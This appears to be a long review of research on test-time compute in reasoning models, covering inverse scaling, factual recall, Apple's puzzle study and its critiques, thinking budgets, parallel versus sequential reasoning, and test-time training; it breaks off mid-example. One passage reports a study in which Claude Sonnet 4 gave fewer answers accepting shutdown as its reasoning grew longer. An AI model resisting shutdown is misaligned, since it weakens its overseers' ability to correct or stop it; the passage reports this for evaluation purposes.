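Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which extra reasoning makes answers worse. Standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, showed no such effect, so the researchers built their own tasks. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant material such as a statement about probabilities or a few lines of Python, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two. In another, the model predicts a student's grade from habits such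 as study time and sleep. A third uses zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives where and does what.

They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked the model to use a given amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens, or used OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In the other, they gave no instruction about length, sampled five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The table shows the results for three models that were asked to reason for longer.

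| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | stable | no clear fall |
| Counting, with irrelevant Python | fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | improved | little change |
| Predicting grades without examples | worse | no clear trend | worse |
| Zebra puzzles | better, then worse, then better | no clear trend | worse |

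Claude was misled mainly by irrelevant material. It often considered the simple answer in its reasoning but then returned to the irrelevant material, apparently because it tried to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 resisted distractions but was misled by familiar wording. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble famous paradoxes, for example one that describes the chance of a shared birthday among the people in a room and then asks how many rooms there are. All three models tended to apply the complicated solution to the famous problem. Adding distractions improved o3's accuracy on these questions, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

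In the grades task, study time was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Claude Opus 4 relied on it when reasoning briefly, but as it reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades much less well. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely fixed this.

Accuracy fell more with length when the models chose how long to reason. With five distractions in the counting task, R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest, and all three models did worse on their longer answers to the zebra puzzles. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own length. But the same pattern would appear if models wrote more when they were already failing to solve a problem. The comparison of the shortest and longest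 zebra solutions fits either explanation, since in the long ones the models tested every hypothesis and kept questioning earlier deductions. The falls under a requested budget are better evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, but they are smaller and differ between models.

Longer reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no right or wrong answer. Gema and colleagues ran 15 sets of questions on attitudes that matter for AI safety. In the set that asked models whether they would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4's share of accepting answers fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning grew longer, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 per cent. They picked out this set because its trend was clear, whereas most of the others had flat or noisy trends. The results are weak evidence that long reasoning makes models less safe, but they are a good reason for developers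 to test a model at every reasoning length that users can select.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a similar pattern in theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether a model can work out what other people know or believe. Long deliberation was associated with failure, limiting the thinking tokens helped, and moderate amounts of reasoning worked best. Extra reasoning helps in mathematics, but *s1* (2025) found that the gains from forcing a model to keep reasoning eventually flatten out.

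### Facts that a model does not know

Unlike a sum, a stranger's date of birth can't be worked out from the question alone. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without search, on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they did not know.

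For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but was right about equally often. The share of questions answered wrongly often went up. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that share rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for xAI's Grok-3 mini.

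Longer thinking mainly changed whether the models attempted an answer. On SimpleQA, 95 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it thought for less time. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined the question 93 per cent of the time and answered correctly the other 7 per cent. The extra attempts might be acceptable to a user who loses little from a wrong guess, but not to a doctor checking a dosage.

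Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Let A be the true answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, W the model's weights and Y everything the model writes. Whatever Y reveals about A must come through W, so

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; W),

where I(A; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about A. More tokens make Y longer but do not change W. If training left no trace of someone's birthday in the weights, the model's chance of guessing it is about 1 in 365 after ten tokens or ten million.

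Thinking can still help with factual questions despite the bound, because a short answer may not use everything the weights contain. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b improved by 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, but gained nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning off. The bound does not apply to a model that can search the web, because searching adds new information.

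Long reasoning can also make a model more confident in a guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 46 per cent of the way through the model's reasoning at low effort and 17 per cent of the way through at high effort. At high effort, the model therefore spent a larger share of its reasoning after the wrong answer had appeared. It did not necessarily guess sooner, because the same starting point is a smaller fraction of a longer text.

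*TuringSpace* (2026) found the same thing in interactive visual puzzles. When open models formed a wrong idea of how a puzzle worked, their reasoning included doubts about it at least once in 89.4 per cent of attempts, but they gave it up in only 7.5 per cent. The reasoning contained invented observations in 58 per cent of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85 per cent of the longest quarter. Part of that rise is expected because longer text has more room for inventions.

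### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known claim that longer thinking fails came from Apple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that reasoning models collapse completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They used puzzles because they could change the size N while keeping the rules the same, and because a simulator could check every move. The four puzzles were:

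- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards.
- River Crossing: take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
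- Blocks World: rearrange N stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models with and without long reasoning on puzzles of different sizes. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They took 25 answers per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The pattern was the same when the ordinary models were sampled repeatedly to use as many tokens as the reasoning models.

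| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which reasoning models largely failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with N | about 30 blocks |

Two further results strengthened the paper's case. As the puzzles got larger, the models used more thinking tokens until about the point where their accuracy collapsed, then used fewer, although they had plenty of budget left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

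### Were the tests fair?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied the same month that the experiments measured the limits of the test more than the limits of reasoning. Its first objection is that the models had to write out every move, at about ten tokens per move. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, which is five times the output limit.

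The table shows how the length grows. Its last two columns give the chance of a perfect list if the model's accuracy on each move stays at 99 or 99.9 per cent regardless of the puzzle's size.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Perfect list at 99% per move | Perfect list at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
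| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

So the objection is right for 13 disks and above, where no model could have passed. It may also be right for 12, because the prompt asked for the complete list of moves every time the model explored a solution in its reasoning, and two lists would not fit within the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the results above 12 disks. But the models failed at around eight disks, where a list takes only 2,550 tokens.

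Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This probably happened in some cases, but it does not explain the typical failure. A list that stops early contains only legal moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40 to 50 of 255.

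The collapse in the table may come from a small, constant error rate per move. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so such a rate is enough to cut success from 73 to 8 per cent over three extra disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that R1 also collapsed when it always chose the most likely token. That rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but the most likely token may sometimes be wrong. A better argument against a constant error rate is that Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. With a constant rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move in both puzzles.

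Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so models scored zero for failing impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases as well. The finding for smaller puzzles remains, because the models mostly failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings, and made their first mistake around the fourth crossing.

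A third fault was in Blocks World, where the original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves but the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding the shortest sequence is much harder than finding a valid one. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a valid sequence.

Lawsen also changed the form of the answer, asking for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials for a precise success rate, but the result is not surprising, since the recursive solution is a textbook exercise that the models have surely seen many times.

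Shojaee and colleagues reply that using a program shows nothing about whether the model can reason through the steps itself. On Tower of Hanoi, the two sides' experiments are quite consistent. The models already have the algorithm, so they can write the program, and adding the algorithm to the prompt does not help. They fail when they have to carry it out themselves for hundreds of moves. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends largely on how one defines reasoning. Putting the algorithm in the prompt is a less informative test on Checker Jumping, because the algorithm provided was a trial-and-error search with backtracking. Following it means exploring many dead ends, which is hardly easier than solving the puzzle.

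### Puzzles with the faults removed

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each request starting from the position the last one had reached, so no single answer came near the output limit. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies took turns, they struggled from four disks, mostly because they made legal moves back and forth without progress. One wrong move still ruins the whole solution, so this experiment does not show whether the failures came from weak planning or from small errors that add up.

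River Crossing turned out very differently. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. Repeating two moves solves this puzzle. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back, so every actor is always beside the right agent. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and none follows a simple pattern. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested one model with ten trials per setting, so their success rates are rough. But the contrast shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, both in Apple's comparison between puzzles and in the replies.

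Newer models still fail when they have to keep track of many steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles of adjustable size, including Tower of Hanoi. It describes a sharp collapse in performance once a solution is longer than the model can keep track of.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a different benchmark, where the length of the reasoning chain, or depth, can vary. At a depth of 15, without tools and at high reasoning effort, Sol answered 10 of 10 questions correctly and Opus 6 of 10. At a depth of 127 each got 3 of 100, and at 255 Sol got 1 and Opus none, about what guessing would give. The test concentrated on the greater depths, so it does not show where the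 decline begins.

With tools, both models answered all ten shallow questions, and accuracy on the deep ones was 88 per cent (44 of 50), compared with 1 per cent without tools. As in Lawsen's test with the Lua program, the models did far better when a computer carried out the steps. For a task with hundreds of dependent steps, letting the model run code therefore looks like a better use of money than paying for longer reasoning.

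## How do deployed models use a larger thinking budget?

Longer reasoning improves some answers, wastes money on others and makes a few worse, so how long a deployed model thinks has to be decided for each question. Depending on the product, the application developer, the user, a separate program or the model itself may make that decision.

### Token budgets, effort levels and routers

OpenAI released o1 in 2024 as a separate model, so users picked it for hard problems and switched back to GPT-4o for quick ones. In February 2025, Anthropic combined the two kinds of model in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer immediately or write a chain of thought first. Programmers limited the length of the chain with a token budget, which the software developer Simon Willison says could be from 1,024 to 128,000 tokens. One example in Anthropic's documentation allows 16,000 tokens in all and 10,000 for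 thinking, so at least 6,000 remain for the answer. The model can stop thinking well before it reaches the budget.

OpenAI instead offered three levels of reasoning effort: low, medium and high. At each level, the model still writes more tokens for hard questions than for easy ones. OpenAI trained its open model, gpt-oss, to adjust its reasoning to the level given in a line of its instructions. Named levels are easier to choose than token counts, but they make the cost of a single answer harder to predict.

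GPT-5, which OpenAI released in mid-2025, came with a router, a component that decides whether a question needs quick processing or longer reasoning. The router has to judge difficulty before the model attempts the question, and the wording can mislead it. "Is 2⁶⁷ − 1 a prime number?" is short, but answering it takes a lot of arithmetic unless the model has memorized the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, uses what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model sets its own reasoning depth. In principle, this lets it keep going when a first attempt fails. Developers can override the depth it sets. *The Thinking Dial*, a newsletter article from the same month, describes how the main companies had moved to adjustable reasoning.

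| Model | Released | Who sets the depth | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Developer | Off, or a token budget |
| GPT-5 | Mid-2025 | Router | Quick or deeper reasoning |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Developer | None, low, medium, high, extra-high |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Model, unless the developer overrides it | Low, medium, high, max |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Developer | Low, medium, high |

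The names of thinking settings do not mean the same thing at different companies. "High" is Google's top setting but the second-highest at OpenAI and Anthropic. A higher setting also does not always produce better answers. On the factual questions in the last section, o4-mini was right about equally often at its lowest and highest settings.

### Making a model think for longer or shorter

Developers of commercial models have published little about how their thinking-budget settings work. The simplest public method is the "budget forcing" of *s1*. A reasoning model normally writes a special token when it has finished thinking, and then gives its answer. Budget forcing shortens the reasoning by inserting that token as soon as the model reaches the limit, and lengthens it by blocking the token and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop.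 After the added "Wait", it reread the word and found three.

The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 15 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition. Using budget forcing to block the end of thinking raised this to 17, though the two extra problems could easily be luck. Accuracy levelled off after six blocks, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

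Asking the model to limit its own reasoning worked badly. When the prompt set a maximum number of tokens, the model kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it could not count tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps. A general instruction to think for a long time did make the reasoning longer.

Another approach is to sample answers until one falls under a length limit. In one experiment, keeping only answers with under 3,500 thinking tokens took an average of 655 attempts per problem, and accuracy fell as the limit was relaxed. Long answers often include attempts to repair an early mistake, so this does not mean that a tighter limit would help.

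*It's Not That Simple* (2025) argues that most of the improvement in charts of budget forcing comes from cutting the reasoning short at small budgets. A model does better with 4,000 tokens than when forced to stop after 500, but it may never do better than if left to stop by itself. The paper found that adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, because the model may switch back and forth between answers. Models that learn to think for longer during reinforcement learning do exceed their earlier best. A fair test of extra thinking therefore starts where the model would have stopped by itself, and on that test *s1* solved two more problems.

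Developers can also teach a model to control its length. *L1* (2025) states the desired length in the prompt and uses reinforcement learning with a reward of roughly

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested tokens − tokens used|,

where α is a small constant. The model therefore earns most when it is right at about the requested length.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew the length limit for each training answer at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, instead of using the usual fixed limit of 90,000. Under the fixed limit, a correct answer just below 90,000 tokens earned full reward and one just above it earned nothing. Under the random limit, a correct answer of 75,000 tokens had an even chance of being within the limit, so it earned half the reward on average. This encouraged the model to shorten its longest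 answers while still rewarding it for using many tokens on hard problems. In these experiments, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of reasoning length as training went on, and the random limit made the line steeper.

Training on longer and longer answers soon took too much compute. When answers averaged 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 GPUs. Zhang and colleagues therefore used more tokens at run time instead, spread over several shorter texts.

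### One long chain or many shorter ones

A model with a budget of 16,000 tokens per question could use them all in one chain, or it could write many shorter solutions and vote. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, adding "Wait" to lengthen a chain, as in *s1*. The table shows their results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

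| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, stopping by itself | 385 | 82.2% |
| One chain, slightly extended | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| One chain, extended many times | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| Separate chains with a vote | about 16,000 | about 92% |

The model can write about 40 solutions of its usual length with 16,000 tokens. The same pattern held for the other two models and on two harder sets of problems, although the gap varied.

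Ghosal and colleagues suggest that longer thinking makes a model's answers more variable. They picture the answers as a bell curve whose centre lies a distance d from the right answer, and the reward as another bell curve around the right answer. Making the first curve wider helps at first, because more answers land near the right one. Eventually it spreads them too thinly. If σₐ is the width of the answer curve and σᵣ that of the reward curve, the average reward is highest when

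σₐ² + σᵣ² = d².

If d is smaller than σᵣ, the model is already close to the right answer, and any extra variation makes things worse. In the experiments, the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how much they vary, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 on GSM8K as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

This explanation is only an analogy, since a maths answer that is off by one gets no partial credit. Ghosal and colleagues also call the early gains an illusion, which seems too strong, because a model that corrects a real mistake after "Wait" gives the user a better answer.

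In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give a simpler reason, which is that the models were bad at correcting themselves. They tested QwQ, several models distilled from R1 and another open model, LIMO, on 90 AIME problems, prompting each to continue its reasoning 40 more times. The models corrected a wrong answer less than 10 per cent of the time. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept its wrong answer in 72 per cent of revisions. QwQ did so in only 32 per cent, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

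Yang and colleagues give a formula for when revision pays. If p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and d the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d.

Suppose a model's revisions fix 8 per cent of its wrong answers and spoil 4 per cent of its right ones. At these rates, revision raises accuracy by 2 points if the model starts at 50 per cent, but lowers it by 1.6 points if it starts at 80 per cent. If r is the share of wrong answers fixed and d is the share of right answers spoiled, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of r ÷ (r + d), which is 67 per cent here. This may be one reason extra thinking lowered accuracy so much on easy problems.

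Zeng and colleagues found a correct answer more often among separate solutions than among successive revisions that used the same number of tokens. Voting among 16 solutions instead of 2 raised the 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score from 59.8 to 72.9 per cent, but its score on GPQA's science questions only from 61.4 to 63.3. Revision did better at small budgets because voting needs at least three solutions to help. Revision improved the student up to about 10,000 tokens.

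Zeng and colleagues also noticed that correct solutions tended to be shorter than wrong ones to the same question, so they divided each answer's votes by the logarithm of the average length of its solutions. With 16 solutions, this beat an ordinary vote on AIME for three of the five models and did worse for the other two. The differences were at most about 2 points, or two problems out of 90.

### When one chain does better

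Both studies made models keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, which may explain why separate chains did better. *L1* found the opposite with models trained to reason at a requested length. At the same total number of tokens, voting over shorter chains was almost always worse than writing one longer chain.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for sequential work on 456 hard programming-contest problems. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write a program, judge whether it was correct, and rewrite it if not. At run time, the model judged each program eight times and stopped if every verdict was positive. Otherwise it received one of the negative verdicts, with the reasoning behind it, and tried again. Each sequence could last up to 16 rounds, and the system could run up to 16 sequences in parallel.

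| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate programs, best-rated chosen | 160,000 | 45% |
| One line of checking and rewriting | 160,000 | 49% |
| One line, more rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| Up to 16 lines of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

Rewriting worked better here than it had for Zeng and colleagues, probably because the model had learned to judge programs. In the first stage of that training, the share of programs it approved that were correct rose from about 78 to 89 per cent. The negative verdict also gave the model new information about what to fix, which "Wait" does not. More rounds stopped helping after about 500,000 tokens. Running several lines of rewriting added another 6 points but used about 15 times as many tokens.

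The parallel method was still limited by how well the model could choose which program to submit. In a test with eight separate programs and no rewriting, an early version of the model wrote at least one correct program for 54 per cent of problems but submitted a correct one for only 48 per cent.

A single chain of thought has its clearest advantage when each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on long step-by-step tasks. Chain of thought improved accuracy far more than voting among answers written without it, which used the same number of tokens and helped only slightly.

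*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this advantage can be exponential on some problems that ask whether points in a network are connected. For example, on a route with 20 forks in a row, each with one right turn, a chain too short to test the turns has to guess, and succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the dead ends are short, a chain with room to try each turn and go back needs only a small multiple of 20 steps. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes a related argument about hard problems in general, that the ones left unsolved need so many samples that further progress depends on putting more compute into individual answers.

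*s1* also claims that sequential scaling works better, but its evidence is weak. It compared its fine-tuned model with voting over up to 64 samples from the original Qwen model, so the difference may come from the fine-tuning. Combining separate chains from the fine-tuned model improved accuracy further, and a search guided by a process reward model did better than making the chain longer.

The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, also limits sequential scaling. When *s1* allowed up to 512 reasoning steps, the model ran past its window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems, and accuracy dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues could test revision on only two of their five low-cost models, because the others' windows could not fit both an answer and a full-length critique of it.

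### Waiting for an answer

Parallel chains finish much sooner than a single chain with the same total number of tokens. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens a second, sixteen copies working in parallel can each write a 20,000-token chain in just under seven minutes. One chain of 320,000 tokens would take about an hour and 47 minutes.

In practice, the chains vary in length, and the wait depends on the longest one, as *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) points out. If one of the sixteen runs to 35,000 tokens, the user waits 700 seconds unless the system votes without it. Voting adds almost no time, but a judge that writes out its reasoning can add minutes.

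The single long chain also takes more compute than the sixteen shorter ones, even with the same total number of tokens, because attention makes each new token require more operations than the last. By the formula given earlier, a model with a width of 8,000 would do roughly three to five times as many operations for the long chain. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) argues that a model cannot reason for weeks unless the compute per new token stops growing, and proposes a way to stop that growth in existing models.

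### Heavy-compute modes

The most expensive products give a model much more compute than its ordinary settings allow, often by running several lines of reasoning at once. Anthropic distinguishes serial scaling, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks for longer, from parallel scaling. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* explains that Anthropic tested parallel scaling on AIME and GPQA by generating 256 responses per question and picking one with a learned scoring model. For software problems, Anthropic also discarded programs that failed the tests the model could see. R&D World gives the AIME 2024 scores as 61.3 per cent for a single response with extended thinking and 80.0 per cent with the additional compute. Anthropic used this method for benchmarks and did not offer it to customers when it released the model.

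Other companies sell such modes but say much less about them. When OpenAI launched o1 pro mode in December 2024, it said only that the mode used more compute to think harder. It later said that GPT-5 Pro uses parallel compute. Google describes Gemini's Deep Think as considering many ideas at once and combining or revising them, and xAI says that Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents that work in parallel and compare results. None of these descriptions specifies how many lines of reasoning the system runs, how long they are or exactly how it arrives at one answer.

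Outsiders therefore have to infer the compute from prices and waiting times. *The Thinking Dial* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro costs 21 dollars per million input tokens, about 12 times as much as the standard thinking model, and that Deep Think takes minutes to answer. The price is consistent with around a dozen parallel lines of reasoning, but it is weak evidence for that number because it also includes whatever profit OpenAI takes, and because parallel lines can share the work of reading the prompt.

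The gains that companies report for their own products are moderate. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 78 per cent on the 2024 AIME and o1 pro mode scored 86 per cent. When a problem counted as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts, the scores were 67 and 80 per cent. The gap was wider on the stricter test, as one would expect from a system that chooses among several attempts, since voting makes answers more consistent. OpenAI also reported that outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro's answers to those of the standard thinking model on about two-thirds of more than 1,000 difficult prompts.

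Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 and reported that it scored 48.4 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Google also said the system had helped researchers resolve 18 open problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Neither claim shows how much the extra compute contributed, because there are no results for the same model at its ordinary setting. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Thinking Dial* cites VentureBeat's view that this model's high setting works like a lightweight Deep Think.

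## Can extra compute go into weights or hidden states instead of text?

The methods so far use extra compute to write longer chains of reasoning, more samples, or checks. Test-time training methods instead use it to change the model's weights for the problem it is solving. Latent reasoning methods do more computation in the model's hidden states, the numbers it holds internally, before the model writes anything.

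### Training on the problem itself

Normally a model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so whatever it works out about a problem exists only in its text. Test-time training adds a short round of learning:

1. Build training examples out of the problem.
2. Adjust a small set of weights in a few gradient steps, each of which reduces the model's error on those examples.
3. Answer with the adjusted weights.
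4. Discard the change, or keep it for the next problem.

Step 1 is the hard part because the problem comes without its answer. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original 2020 version was for image classifiers. The program rotated each test image, trained the model to recognise the rotation, and then had it classify the image. This raised accuracy on corrupted images.

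In language models, step 2 usually uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves this matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, which at a width of 32 hold 262,144 numbers in total. Deleting the thin matrices discards the change.

### ARC puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, made training examples by hiding one known pair at a time. With pairs A, B and C, the model learns to predict each pair from the other two. Rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids gave up to 250 examples per puzzle.

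They tested each part of the method on 80 puzzles with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Without a penalty for errors on the example grids | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair learned separately, without the others as context | 18 |
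| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |

The copies mattered most, probably because a handful of pairs is too little to learn from.

An 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full public evaluation set rose from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. Some of that gain came from voting, because the system also solved transformed versions of each puzzle, reversed the transformations and picked the most common grids. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) measures the two effects separately for a different ARC system, where voting multiplied the score on the private test set by 2.6 and test-time fine-tuning multiplied it by a further 3.

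Akyürek and colleagues' method, combined with another team's network and a program-writing model, reached about 62 per cent on the public puzzles, close to the human average of 60.2. It scored only 47.5 per cent on a semi-private set. The public puzzles may have been in the base model's training data, and the team tuned its settings on 80 of them. Training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one A100 graphics processor, or about seven minutes per puzzle.

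*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) described test-time training as a dominant approach among language-model entries. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons in text, scored 82.8 per cent in the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, and later reasoning models have done better.

The method also works outside grids, though the gains are smaller. With ten examples of each of 27 language and logic tasks, it raised average accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. It helped most on tasks with a regular pattern, such as matching brackets. Accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent on evaluating Boolean expressions, which needs step-by-step calculation.

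### Learning from its own majority answer

Most questions come without worked examples. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote in place of an answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each test question. Answers that match the most common one earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights, and the cycle repeats over the whole set of questions.

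The table shows accuracy with one answer per question, in per cent.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, 500 problems | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | AIME 2024 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 0 |

A model trained on its own voted answers can become more accurate than the vote. On a set of AMC problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training scored more than 20 points higher than a vote over 16 of its answers before training. Unlike voting, training can change which answer the model is most likely to give.

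Part of the gain, however, may have little to do with mathematics, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model seems to have learned, among other things, to finish its answers. Before training, it scored 25.9 per cent on the easiest level of MATH and 36.3 per cent on the middle level, so something other than a lack of knowledge was probably holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and were right 71.2 per cent of the time. The result for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is better evidence, because that model had already learned to reason at length and was allowed 32,768 tokens.

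The method takes a lot of compute. For AIME, Zuo and colleagues went through the questions 80 times on eight A100 processors, generating 64 answers per question each time. That makes 5,120 answers per question, not counting the compute for the updates.

### When the majority is wrong

On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions at the start, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". When the majority answer is wrong but the wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from it and so correctly receive no reward.

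That figure is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose 12 of 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 10 are right, and the other 42 are wrong in different ways. Those 42 correctly earn no reward, but the 12 matching wrong answers are all rewarded and the 10 right answers are not. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, and the probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion.

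| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 7% |
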